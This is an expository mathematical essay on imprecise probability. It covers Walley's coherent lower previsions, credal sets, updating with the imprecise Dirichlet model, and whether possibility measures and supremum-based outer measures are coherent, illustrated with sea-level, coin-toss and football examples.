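shares − x ≥ λ₁(plot − 5) + λ₂(bond − 4)

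The right-hand side is a combination of purchases that the planner already accepts, so they should also accept the left-hand side, which is at least as good. The solution is x = 2.8, with λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.2. Buying a fifth of a bond at the planner's price gives a net gain of −0.8, 0.2 or 1, while buying the shares for 2.8 gives −0.8, 0.2 or 1.2.

A similar programme gives a selling price of 3. Selling the shares for 3 leaves 1, 0 or −1, the same as a fifth of the plot would leave. Two judgements about other contracts have raised the buying price of the shares from 2 to 2.8 and lowered the selling price from 4 to 3.

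Walley calls the resulting prices the natural extension. They are the lowest coherent buying prices that respect the original judgements, so they add nothing beyond what those judgements imply. Natural extension also corrects prices that avoid sure loss but are incoherent, and here it lowers the bond's selling price from 6 to 5. It cannot correct prices that incur a sure loss, because a planner who accepts a sure loss must also accept any multiple of it, which would justify any price for anything and leave the programme with no finite maximum. We therefore have to check for sure loss first. This check is also a linear programme, and *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) studies more efficient ways to solve it.

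### From prices to a set of distributions

Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme with the same optimal value. Here the dual is about probabilities. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of a low, middle and high rise. We minimise the expected value of the shares, 2p + 3q + 4r, over all distributions that give the plot an expected value of at least 5 and the bond one of at least 4. These distributions are the planner's credal set. They form a four-sided region with these corners:

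| Low, middle, high | Plot | Bond | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 5/9, 0, 4/9 | 5.56 | 4 | 2.89 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |

The smallest number in each of the last three columns is a buying price and the largest is a selling price.

The general result is the envelope theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* calls it. A lower prevision is coherent if and only if it is the lower envelope of a set M of distributions:

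E̲(f) = min { expected value of f under P : P in M }

Each coherent lower prevision on all gambles corresponds to exactly one closed, convex set M. Convexity means that M contains every mixture of its members. When there are infinitely many possibilities, the distributions in M need only be additive for finitely many mutually exclusive events.

The theorem is about gambles, and bounds on the probabilities of events alone can lose information. The planner's credal set gives a low rise a probability between 0 and 5/9, a middle rise one between 0 and 1, and a high rise one between 0 and 1/2. If we kept only these bounds, the prices of the shares would move apart to 2.44 and 3.5. We couldn't tell from the bounds, for instance, that a low rise is at least as probable as a high one. With a single distribution, nothing is lost, because the probabilities of events determine every expected value.

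### Where the Dutch book argument needs a single price

De Finetti's argument for additivity also uses bets. Suppose a person will buy or sell bets that pay 1, at prices of 0.3 for a middle rise, 0.2 for a high rise and 0.6 for "middle or high". A bookmaker sells them the bet on "middle or high" for 0.6 and buys the other two from them for 0.5. The payoffs cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 0.1. If the price of "middle or high" were 0.4, the bookmaker would reverse every trade and again gain 0.1. The person avoids a sure loss only if the price of "middle or high" is 0.5, the sum of the other two prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general proof and the converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the probability axioms.

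Both of the bookmaker's schemes need a person who will buy and sell at the same price. De Finetti's definition of a price requires this, because the person must accept c(f − x) for every real c, positive or negative. The statistician Cedric Smith questioned the requirement in 1961, Peter Williams weakened it in 1975, and Walley dropped it. Under his condition for avoiding sure loss, a person must buy at their buying price but need not sell at it.

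Suppose 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 are only buying prices. To carry out the first scheme, the bookmaker must buy the bets on "middle" and "high" at the planner's selling prices. If these are 0.4 and 0.3, the bookmaker pays 0.7, receives 0.6 for the other bet and loses 0.1. A buying price of 0.4 for "middle or high" would still be incoherent, because buying the two separate bets amounts to buying it for 0.5. Lower and upper probabilities therefore need not be additive, but the lower probability of a union of exclusive events must be at least the sum of their lower probabilities, and its upper probability must be at most the sum of their upper probabilities.

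De Finetti was unconvinced by imprecision. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) reports that his remarks about it were few and mostly critical, but that the theory he knew was not yet well developed. Some objections to de Finetti's own theory also apply to Walley's. A person with bad prices can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker, so the threat of an actual loss is weak. A sure loss is more convincing as a sign that the person's judgements conflict.

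### The generalised Bayes rule

To update on an event B, Walley considers a contract that the parties call off, returning any money paid, unless B occurs. If the contract is on f and its price is x, the buyer's gain is f − x when B occurs and 0 otherwise. The conditional lower prevision E̲(f | B) is the x that solves:

E̲( I_B (f − x) ) = 0

Here I_B is 1 if B occurs and 0 otherwise. The equation has exactly one solution when B has positive lower probability. In this regular case, the solution is also the smallest value we get by applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set.

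Miranda gives an example with three horses in a race, and we can use the same numbers for the three bands. Suppose the probability of a low rise is between 0.3 and 0.6, of a middle rise between 0.25 and 0.4, and of a high rise between 0.1 and 0.3. The planner then learns that the rise will not be low. A called-off bet on "high" at price x gains 1 − x if the rise is high and loses x if it is middle. Its lowest expected value is 0.1(1 − x) − 0.4x, which is zero at x = 0.2, so 0.2 is the new lower probability. The new upper probability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or about 0.55. The interval for a high rise has moved up from [0.1, 0.3] to [0.2, 0.55] and become wider. In some problems the interval widens whatever is observed, which is called dilation.

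If the lower probability of B is zero, the equation no longer determines E̲(f | B), whose smallest coherent value is the worst payoff within B. Walley's regular extension is less cautious. It applies Bayes' rule to every distribution that gives B positive probability and ignores the rest.

Walley justifies conditional prices with two principles. Under the updating principle, a person's current prices for called-off contracts are also their prices after learning only B. Under the conglomerative principle, a gamble that is desirable given each possible observation is desirable now. The second principle is controversial when there are infinitely many possible observations. De Finetti rejected its consequences because they exclude some probabilities that are additive only for finite collections of events. Williams's theory omits the principle, so his conditional previsions are always lower envelopes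 of precise ones, which isn't true of Walley's. But without the principle, infinitely many trades, each acceptable, can add up to a sure loss.

### A bag of marbles and a coin

In 1996 Walley applied the theory to a simple statistical problem. Someone draws marbles from a closed bag containing an unknown number of colours, replacing each one, and gets blue, green, blue, blue, green, red. The problem is to find the probability that the next marble is red. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the proportions of K colours answers 2/(6 + K), which is 0.25 if we count only "red" and "not red", 0.22 for three colours and 0.125 for ten.

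Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses many priors at once. A Dirichlet distribution over the proportions θ₁, …, θ_K has a density proportional to:

θ₁^(st₁ − 1) × … × θ_K^(st_K − 1)

The numbers t₁, …, t_K are the expected proportions before any draws, and they sum to 1. The number s is the strength of the prior, measured in observations. If a colour with expected proportion t appears a times in n draws, its expected proportion becomes (a + st)/(n + s). Walley fixes s and lets the expected proportions take all values between 0 and 1, so the probability that the next marble has this colour lies between:

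a/(n + s) and (a + s)/(n + s)

Before any draws, the interval is [0, 1]. With s = 2, one red marble in six draws gives [1/8, 3/8], however many colours we distinguish.

With two categories, the Dirichlet distribution is the beta distribution. For the coin that gave seven heads in ten tosses, s = 2 gives a probability of heads on the next toss between 7/12 and 9/12, or 0.58 and 0.75. The most extreme posterior distributions for the bias are Beta(7, 5) and Beta(9, 3), where the two numbers count heads and tails, with the two imaginary tosses of the prior added to one side or the other. They give a bias above 0.5 probabilities of 0.73 and 0.97. Other values of s lead to different intervals:

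| s | Next toss is heads | Bias above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 0.50 to 0.99 |

The uniform prior gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.89, which lie inside all these intervals. The second observer's answer of 0.57 for the next toss is just below the interval for s = 2, because their prior has a strength of 18 tosses and isn't in Walley's set.

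### How large should s be?

The width of the interval for the next observation is s/(n + s), so it falls from 1 to 1/2 after s observations. If s is close to zero, a single toss that lands heads makes heads almost certain on the next toss. As s grows without limit, the interval after any fixed number of tosses approaches [0, 1], whatever the results.

In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) argues for s ≥ 1 from frequentist testing. With s = 1, the hypothesis that the coin's bias is at most 0.5 has a probability between 0.055 and 0.172. These bounds are the probabilities that a fair coin gives at least eight heads and at least seven heads in ten tosses, which are the p-values excluding and including the observed result. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the usual p-value is 0.090, which is also in the interval. The interval therefore covers the p-values for both stopping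 plans without depending on the plan. With s = 2, the model also includes the uniform prior for two categories. But Bernard regards the choice of s as unsettled, and no accepted principle sets an upper limit on it.

A common convention is to choose s so that one observation halves the imprecision, but the resulting s depends on the question. For the next toss of a coin, s = 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) applies the convention to the probability that a value from one population is no larger than a value from another. After one observation from each population, the remaining imprecision is (s² + 2s)/(s + 1)², which equals 1/2 when s = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

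*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) objects that setting s = 2 makes estimates change too fast when a category has a count of zero. The paper concerns failures that disable several components at once, which are rare and may be missing from the records. Suppose engineers expect 0.6% of failures to disable every pump in a plant. If none of the next ten failures does so, setting s = 2 reduces this expectation to 0.1%, even though ten failures provide almost no evidence about an event this rare. With s = 100, it would fall only to 0.55%. The paper proposes using a range of values for s, as Walley had also suggested for informative priors.

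The model is also more informative before any data than it seems. It initially gives the interval [0, 1] for any single toss, but Bernard notes that it gives narrower intervals for some other events. The probability that the first two tosses differ is at most s/(2(s + 1)), which is 1/3 for s = 2, so the model rules out a fair coin's value of 1/2 before any toss is seen. Intervals can also stay wide after many trials. If an event has not occurred in 100 trials, the model with s = 1 gives a probability between 0 and 0.905 that its chance exceeds one in a thousand. If there is any chance of misrecording a toss, the intervals may never narrow, which is an extreme case of inertia.

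In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin derive lower and upper probabilities for the next observation directly from past observations, without a prior or a choice of its strength. They make no assumption about the number of categories, but their method applies to fewer problems.

### Bets, evidence or a hidden belief

Walley interprets the prices as dispositions to bet, and the credal set as a summary of those dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought most models capture only some of a person's dispositions, so the gap between a person's buying and selling prices might be narrower than the model shows.

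Under a different interpretation, the person has a single precise distribution, and the set contains the candidates that nobody has yet ruled out. Statisticians who try several priors to see how much the answer changes often think this way. Miranda distinguishes this incompleteness, which better introspection or more computation could reduce, from indeterminacy, where the person really neither prefers one of two bets nor considers them equal. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought indeterminacy was the interesting case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, declining to give a number may reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one.

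Ellsberg's urn, in which only the share of red marbles is known, can separate these two cases. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they were maximising expected value under a hidden distribution, the first preference would mean that red is more probable than blue, and the second would mean the reverse. No distribution satisfies both conditions, so introspection could not uncover one.

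Others take the set to describe what the evidence supports, regardless of how anyone is disposed to act. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that an imprecise belief can be the only rational response to some evidence. Mark Kaplan argues that someone who forms precise probabilities without evidence for them is "not giving evidence its due". On this view precision can be a fault, whereas under the betting interpretation a person can have a single price for each bet and still be coherent.

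The mathematics of prices is the same under all three interpretations, but the treatment of mixtures differs. In the earlier example, two experts both considered two events independent, but the average of their distributions makes the events dependent. The two distributions produce the same prices as the convex set that also contains this average. A person who thinks that one of the experts is right has a reason to exclude the average, but their buying and selling prices are the same whether they exclude it or not. The definition of independence also depends on the interpretation. Someone looking for the right distribution can ask whether the events are independent under each candidate, while someone who thinks in terms of bets asks whether learning about one event would change their prices for the other. These tests are equivalent for a single distribution, apart from complications with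 events of probability zero, but they can give different answers for a credal set.

The betting interpretation is a poor fit for sea level at the end of the century, because the planner will probably not be alive when the bet is settled. The evidential interpretation suits the case better, but it leaves open how wide the set should be. Even for seven heads in ten tosses, where everyone agrees on the evidence, the width depends on s, and the evidence doesn't determine its value.

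## Whether possibility measures fit inside Walley's theory

A possibility function also determines a credal set if we read the possibility of an event as the lowest price at which someone would sell a bet on it. Robin Giles suggested this reading in 1982. With this reading, the possibilities of events obey all of Walley's rules. But those rules also cover payoffs that vary from one value to the next, and the supremum formula behind Houssineau's outer measures breaks the rules for those payoffs.

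### The distributions a possibility function allows

With possibilities of 1 for a low rise, 0.7 for a middle one and 0.2 for a high one, the planner's credal set contains every distribution that gives "high" a probability of at most 0.2 and "middle or high" a probability of at most 0.7. The bounds for all other events follow from these two. The set has four corners, and the last column uses the earlier flood chances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3:

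| Low | Middle | High | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.038 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.068 |

The possibilities are coherent upper probabilities if, for every event, some distribution in the set gives it a probability equal to its possibility. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, proves that they are coherent by extending the prices to all gambles and checking his three conditions. When there are finitely many values, a shorter argument works. Take an event A with possibility a. Put probability a on the most possible value in A, and 1 − a on a value whose possibility is 1. An event that contains the second value has possibility 1, so its probability can't exceed its possibility. An event that contains only the first value has probability a and a possibility of at least a. The distribution therefore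 belongs to the set, so it gives A a probability of at most a. That probability is also at least a, because A contains the first value, so it equals A's possibility.

The two constraints on the planner's set are the confidence statements from which we first derived the function, that the rise will be low (at least 0.3) and that it will be low or middle (at least 0.8). Dubois and Prade showed in 1992 that lower bounds on the probabilities of nested sets lead to a possibility measure. Their 1997 paper *Bayesian conditioning in possibility theory* describes a possibility distribution as a faithful encoding of such bounds. De Cooman and Aeyels (1999), in *Supremum preserving upper probabilities*, studied nested collections in general and found that Walley's natural extension of the bounds agrees with the possibilistic extension under certain continuity conditions.

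For the coin, the credal set contains every distribution over the bias that, for each level a, gives a probability of at most a to the set of biases whose possibility is at most a. It includes the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior, which gives a bias of at most 0.5 a probability of 0.11, well below its possibility of 0.44.

Some further judgements still give a possibility measure. If the planner thinks the source of the function is only likely to be reliable, and takes "likely" to mean a probability of at least 0.5, Walley's discounting method moves each possibility halfway towards 1. The planner's function becomes 1, 0.85 and 0.6.

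### What no possibility function can express

Few credal sets have a possibility measure as their upper probability. Suppose the planner is at least 0.5 sure that the rise will be middle or high, and at least 0.5 sure that it will be low or middle. Neither of these events contains the other. "Low" and "high" each have upper probability 0.5, but "low or high" has upper probability 1, because half the probability could go to each. Maxitivity would require the upper probability of "low or high" to be 0.5, the maximum of the two separate values.

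Adding a bound can also turn a set of probabilities that corresponds to a possibility measure into one that doesn't. The planner's two statements are lower bounds on a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the rise is no greater than a certain level. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper bound of this kind. Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke (2011) prove in *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures* that a p-box can be a possibility measure only if one of its two bounds takes only the values 0 and 1. The planner's p-box meets this condition because its upper bound is 1 everywhere. It no longer does if the planner adds that "low" has a probability of at most 0.6. The upper probabilities of "low" and "middle" are then 0.6 and 0.7, while that of "low or middle" is still 1, rather than the larger of the two as a possibility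 measure requires.

Because the interval for any event must start at 0 or end at 1, two exclusive events cannot both have positive necessity. If N(A) is positive, any event B outside A has possibility below 1 and therefore necessity 0. This is awkward when experts disagree. If one research group has strong evidence for a low rise and another has evidence for a high rise, the planner cannot use a possibility function to give each a necessity of at least 0.4.

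For the same reason, possibility functions cannot express known chances. A fair coin gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5, and an interval from 0.5 to 0.5 includes neither 0 nor 1. The only precise distribution that a possibility function can express puts all its probability on one value. Martin (2022) warns students in his lecture notes, *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, that probability is not even a special case of possibility.

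Walley's own test case is a football match, about which someone judges that the home team probably won't win, that a win is more probable than a draw, and that a draw is more probable than a loss. If w, d and l are the three probabilities, the judgements mean that w ≤ 1/2, w ≥ d and d ≥ l. The credal set is a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The probability of a win therefore lies between 1/3 and 1/2, so no possibility function can represent the judgements exactly. The best we can do is enclose the triangle in a larger set. Possibilities of 1 for a win, 2/3 for a draw and 1/3 for a loss do this, but they widen the interval for a win to [1/3, 1].

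### Walley's objections

Walley also doubts that possibility theory does its narrower job well. He first questions what degrees of possibility mean. Zadeh had explained them as degrees of ease or feasibility. That works for how many eggs someone could eat for breakfast, but if we hear that Mary is young, it is hard to say how easy it is for her to be 20. Walley thinks that interpreting the degrees as upper probabilities solves this problem, and he knows of no other interpretation that justifies the usual maximum and minimum rules.

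When possibility values have no clear meaning, people choose them arbitrarily. Zadeh translated "likely" into a possibility function over probabilities, but he gave a probability of 0.8 a possibility of 0.9 in one example and 0.5 in the next. Walley prefers to translate such words into a single bound, for example a lower probability of 0.5 for "probable" and 0.75 for "very probable". He admits that these figures are somewhat arbitrary too, but a translator has to choose only one number instead of a whole curve.

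Walley's most serious complaint concerns independence. In his example, two witnesses make separate reports, each with a lower probability of 0.5 of being true. He compares three ways of treating the reports as independent within imprecise probability, and all three give a lower probability of 0.25 that both are true. If we instead describe the witnesses by possibility functions and combine these with a minimum, we get a lower probability of 0.5.

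Houssineau's product rule also gives 0.5. It reduces the possibility that both reports are false from 0.5 to 0.25, which agrees with the other models. But the necessity of a conjunction is always the smaller of the two necessities, whichever rule produced the joint function. 0.5 would be the right lower probability only if the witnesses were always right or wrong together. When a witness's reliability is random, a user of outer measures can avoid this problem by moving the reliability to the random part of the model. When it is fixed but unknown, the objection still applies to anyone who wants to use necessities as betting prices.

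Walley also found that the minimum rule for combining evidence in general gives different results from natural extension and does not always preserve coherence. He still expected possibility measures to be useful in expert systems (programs that reason from stored expert judgements) when the information is expressed in vague words such as "young" or "tall".

### Simplicity and ease of assessment

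The defence of possibility theory rests largely on its simplicity. A possibility function needs one number for each value, while a general lower probability needs one for each event other than the empty set and the whole space. For three bands of sea level that is three numbers against six, but for twenty bands it is 20 against 1,048,574. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, call the theory "certainly the simplest competitor for probability theory" and add that this simplicity lets other theories use it as an approximation. In the football example, the approximation is safe because the wider set includes everything the judgements allow, but it loses the information that a win probably won't happen.

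Assessment is often easy too. An expert who would struggle to give a full credal set can usually say how sure they are of a narrow range, a wider one and a very wide one, and these ranges are nested because each contains the one before. Dubois also derives possibility functions from standard inequalities of probability theory. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. If the planner trusts only a forecast's mean of 50 centimetres and standard deviation of 10, a rise of 70 centimetres gets a possibility of 1/4. The resulting function covers every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. For some problems this answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't for the translation of words like "likely".

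Dubois and colleagues also offer a meaning for the numbers that doesn't require separate buying and selling prices. They let a person bet at a single price, as de Finetti did, but deny that the prices reveal the person's beliefs completely. The beliefs are weights on sets of values, and when forced to bet, the person divides the weight of each set equally among its members. The planner's weights were 0.3 on "low", 0.5 on "low or middle" and 0.2 on all three bands, so the betting rates are:

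- low: 0.3 + 0.5/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.617
- middle: 0.5/2 + 0.2/3 ≈ 0.317
- high: 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067

An observer who sees only the rates can't recover the weights, because many sets of weights give the same rates. Dubois and colleagues recommend assuming the least committed beliefs that fit the rates, and prove that these always form a possibility measure. If p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … are the betting rates, the weight on the set of the i most probable values is i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁). For the rates above, this gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 again.

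The proposal links possibilities to behaviour in a definite way, but it has two drawbacks. Someone who bets evenly on three bands gets possibility 1 for each, even if they know from long records that the three are equally frequent. The betting rates also depend on how we divide the cases, as they did under the principle of indifference.

Martin concedes that a theory this simple can't suit every application, but argues that it suits statistics. We estimate a parameter by its most possible value, test a hypothesis by checking whether it is possible enough, and form a confidence region from all the values that are possible enough. None of these tasks requires a precise probability for the parameter. The argument is good for these tasks, but it doesn't cover prediction or choice, where we need expected values.

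### Two formulas for an expected payoff

Suppose a quantity has two possible values, with possibilities 1 and 0.5, and the payoff is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The supremum formula multiplies each payoff by its possibility and keeps the larger product, which is 0.5. If both payoffs increase by 1, the products are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the formula gives 1. Walley's theory requires 1.5, because adding 1 to every payoff must raise every price by exactly 1.

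These values are incoherent as selling prices. Someone who sells the second contract for 1 ends up with 0 or −1. Giving the first contract away would leave them in the same position, yet they demand 0.5 for it. When payoffs are never negative, these prices don't lead to a sure loss, because each is at least the contract's payoff at the most possible value of the unknown quantity. With negative payoffs, the formula gives stranger results. It values a certain loss of 1 at −0.5, so the person would pay no more than 0.5 to be rid of it.

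The example generalizes to any value whose possibility a is strictly between 0 and 1. A contract that pays 2 at that value and 1 elsewhere should be worth 1 + a, but the supremum formula gives the larger of 1 and 2a, which is always less. The formula is therefore coherent only when every possibility is 0 or 1. De Cooman and Aeyels showed that this formula, called the Shilkret integral, is the only one that makes maxitivity hold for all non-negative payoffs as well as for events, so maxitivity for payoffs is incompatible with coherence except in that all-or-nothing case.

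Coherence requires the Choquet integral, which is the natural extension of the possibilities to other payoffs. For a payoff φ, the upper and lower values are:

E̅(φ) = ∫₀¹ sup { φ(θ) : f(θ) ≥ u } du

E̲(φ) = ∫₀¹ inf { φ(θ) : f(θ) ≥ u } du

For each level u between 0 and 1, we find the best (or worst) payoff among the values whose possibility is at least u, and average these payoffs over the levels. In the example, both values qualify when u is at most 0.5, and only the first qualifies when u is higher. The first contract therefore has an upper value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the second has an upper value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, as it should.

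The supremum formula and the Choquet integral agree for a bet on an event about θ, so a table of possibilities doesn't show the difference between them. For other non-negative payoffs, the Choquet integral is never lower than the supremum and is often higher. The planner's upper probability of a flood is 0.06 under the supremum formula and 0.088 under the Choquet integral. The weighted sets also gave 0.088 earlier, and it is the highest chance of a flood at any corner of the credal set.

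The figure of 0.06 also conflicts with the planner's other judgements. If the probability of a flood is at most 0.06, and the chance of a flood is 0.3 after a high rise and at least 0.01 after any other, then the probability of a high rise is at most 0.05/0.29, or about 0.17. But the planner gave it a looser upper bound of 0.2. The flood bond had the same problem, because its selling price was higher than the planner's other prices justified.

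### Predicting the next toss

The choice of formula makes a large difference to predictions. For the coin that gave seven heads in ten tosses, the payoff of a bet on heads has an expected value of θ, and f(θ) has a single peak at 0.7. The Choquet integral then simplifies to:

upper probability of heads = 0.7 + ∫ f(θ) dθ from 0.7 to 1 ≈ 0.85

lower probability of heads = 0.7 − ∫ f(θ) dθ from 0 to 0.7 ≈ 0.51

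The supremum formula gave an interval from 0.67 to 0.71. Both Bayesian observers' answers, 0.667 and 0.57, lie outside that interval but inside the Choquet interval.

Houssineau acknowledged in June 2026 that his outer measure is not coherent after updating. He proposes to update it first and make it coherent afterwards, by choosing a threshold ε and keeping only the values whose possibility is above it:

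P̄_ε(φ) = sup { E[φ(θ, X) | θ] : f(θ) > ε }

This is the highest expected value over a set of distributions, so it is coherent. It no longer multiplies by f, and it counts all values above the threshold equally.

| Method | Lower probability of heads | Upper probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Supremum formula | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Choquet integral | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
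| Threshold of 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.91 |

The Choquet integral averages the threshold results over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so there is no need to pick a single threshold. This matters when there are few values. For example, the planner's upper probability of a flood is 0.3 for any threshold below 0.2 but drops to 0.05 when the threshold reaches 0.2.

Coherence alone doesn't establish that the Choquet interval has the right width. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the Choquet interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.72, while the supremum interval is 0.0005 wide. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 is also coherent, and its interval is 0.002 wide. The Choquet interval stays wide because the credal set includes distributions that put all their probability on biases above 0.7, and others that put it all below. No ordinary prior would lead to such a posterior. Someone who finds the Choquet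 interval too cautious can reasonably question whether the relative likelihood should serve as an upper probability, but that doesn't justify returning to the supremum formula for setting prices.

Houssineau can accept most of this, because he derives probability bounds from the outer measure only when a task needs them, and the incoherence is harmless until then. The incoherence is a problem in the examples where he uses the supremum itself as the upper expected value of a reward.

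### Possibility over probabilities

Many of the limits on possibility functions disappear if we assign possibilities to probability distributions instead of to the values themselves. If the distribution is known exactly, it has possibility 1 and all others have 0. For an ordinary credal set, every member has possibility 1 and all other distributions have 0. Possibilities between 0 and 1 can also grade the distributions, which a credal set can't do. This approach removes the problems with "between 0.4 and 0.6" and with the two camps of experts.

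The coin fits this description because each bias gives a probability distribution for the next toss. So does every model of Houssineau's in which the parameter determines the chances. Walley treated statistical inference this way in a 1997 paper. What he calls a second-order possibility function yields ordinary upper and lower probabilities through the Choquet integral. If the possibility function for an event's chance has a single peak at m, the upper probability is m plus the area under the curve to the right of m, and the lower probability is m minus the area to the left, as we found for heads.

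Walley applied this method to the football match. In the style of fuzzy logic, each judgement becomes a possibility function that grows as the probabilities satisfy it more comfortably. The minimum of the three, rescaled so that its largest value is 1, is:

π(w, d, l) = 9 × min(1 − 2w, w − d, d − l)

wherever all three terms are positive, and 0 elsewhere. It peaks at w = 4/9, d = 1/3 and l = 2/9. A loss then has a probability between 0.11 and 0.28, while the credal set gave a range from 0 to 0.33. Most of this added precision comes from the shape of the curves. The person said only that a draw was more probable than a loss, and never that a large difference was more plausible than a small one.

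Walley also objected that these models need a function over all probability distributions, which is hard to assess and usually requires non-linear optimisation. He also questioned what "true probability" the function described. Someone who says that a win is unlikely may have no exact probability in mind for us to be uncertain about.

De Cooman and Walley (2002), in *A possibilistic hierarchical model for behaviour under uncertainty*, answered the second complaint with bets about someone else's behaviour. A modeller states betting rates on whether a decision maker will agree to buy or sell a risky investment at a given price. They prove that any consistent model of this kind can be interpreted as uncertainty about the behaviour of a Bayesian decision maker. For the coin, a possibility of 0.44 for biases up to 0.5 would mean that the modeller charges at least 0.44 for a contract that pays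 1 if the decision maker would sell a bet on heads for 0.5. *Lower Desirability Functions* (De Cooman, 1999) gives an earlier, more general version, based on the modeller's lower probability that another person will find a gamble desirable.

This gives the second-order numbers a clear meaning, but only where we can imagine a decision maker with exact prices. We don't need one for the coin, because its bias is a physical property that a long run of tosses would reveal. The planner's flood chances are similar, since they describe the storms of a typical year at a given sea level. But no long run would reveal the probability that the rise itself will be high, and a possibility function over that probability's "true" value would describe a quantity that may not exist. The planner does better to assign possibilities to the three bands directly and use the second level only for the floods.

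## Updating from ignorance under the two theories

Someone who knows nothing about a fixed quantity can represent that ignorance with vacuous prices in Walley's theory or with the possibility function f = 1. Both start with bounds of 0 and 1. The generalised Bayes rule usually leaves the bounds there however much data arrives, but ten coin tosses are enough to move them under the possibilistic Bayes' rule.

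### Why a vacuous prior stays vacuous

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.7, and a person has no opinion about which. Their credal set contains every prior distribution over the two candidates. Seven heads in ten tosses are 2.28 times as probable with the 0.7 coin as with the fair one, so Bayes' rule multiplies each prior's odds on the 0.7 coin by 2.28. Across the set, those odds range from zero to infinity both before and after the multiplication, so the probability that the coin is fair can still be anything from 0 to 1. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the multiplier is about 5 × 10³⁵, and the probability still ranges from 0 to 1.

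Walley's equation for called-off contracts gives the same result for any contract and any finite list of candidates. Let φ(θ) be the payoff, x the price, and L(θ) the probability of the data under candidate θ. The parties call the contract off unless these data occur. Since the person has no opinion about θ, the contract's lowest expected value is:

min over θ of { L(θ) × (φ(θ) − x) }

Under the generalised Bayes rule, the buying price is the x that makes this minimum zero. If every L(θ) is positive, the minimum is negative when x is above the smallest payoff and positive when x is below it. The buying price is therefore the smallest payoff, as it was before the data.

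Writers on imprecise probability call this inertia. Data can change vacuous prices only by ruling out a candidate, as a single tail rules out a two-headed coin. Removing the two priors that give one candidate probability 1 doesn't help, because others give it a probability as close to 1 as we like. Firm limits on the prior probability let the data change the prices, but they mean the person had an opinion before the first toss. For example, if the prior probability of a fair coin lies between 0.1 and 0.9, seven heads in ten tosses change the interval to about [0.05, 0.80], and 700 in 1,000 bring the upper end below 10⁻³⁴.

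### Judging candidates against each other

Starting from f = 1, the possibilistic rule gives a fair coin a possibility of 1/2.28, or 0.44, after seven heads in ten tosses, and about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ after 700 in 1,000. To see where the rules diverge, we can write both in terms of the vacuous credal set. For an event A about the coin and data y, the upper probabilities are:

- generalised Bayes rule: sup { P(A and y) ÷ P(y) }
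- possibilistic Bayes' rule: sup { P(A and y) } ÷ sup { P(y) }

Each supremum runs over every P in the set. A prior that is certain of a fair coin gives the data a low probability, but in the first formula this probability is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the second, the denominator is the highest probability that any candidate gives the data, so a candidate loses possibility whenever another gives the data a higher probability.

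This comparison goes beyond the person's original prices. Suppose they treat possibilities as selling prices and plan to sell a bet on "fair" for 0.44 if exactly seven of ten tosses land heads. A fair coin does this with probability 0.117, and the sale then loses 0.56, so the plan loses about 0.07 on average if the coin is fair. It gains about 0.12 on average if the bias is 0.7. Someone with vacuous prices would refuse a contract with these payoffs before the tosses, because its expected value is negative under one of the candidates. Planning to make the sale is therefore incoherent, and so is any other way of learning from vacuous prices when every candidate gives the data a positive probability.

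### Coherent rules for conditional possibility

Dividing one possibility by another isn't incoherent in itself. *Conditional Independence Relations in Possibility Theory* (Vejnarová, 1999) surveys the many conditioning rules that possibility theorists have proposed. In the same year, Walley and Gert de Cooman tested such rules against Walley's theory. They found that most of the rules avoid sure loss but are not coherent, and they proposed new ones that are, according to *Independent products of numerical possibility measures* (Miranda and de Cooman, 2001).

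Janssen, de Cooman and Kerre (1999) restate the main theorem in *Coherent Models for Discrete Possibilistic Systems*. It concerns two variables with finitely many values and a joint possibility function, which we read as a set of upper probabilities. Possibilities for one variable given the other are coherent with the joint function exactly when each lies between the value from division and the value from natural extension. The value from natural extension is the most cautious coherent choice.

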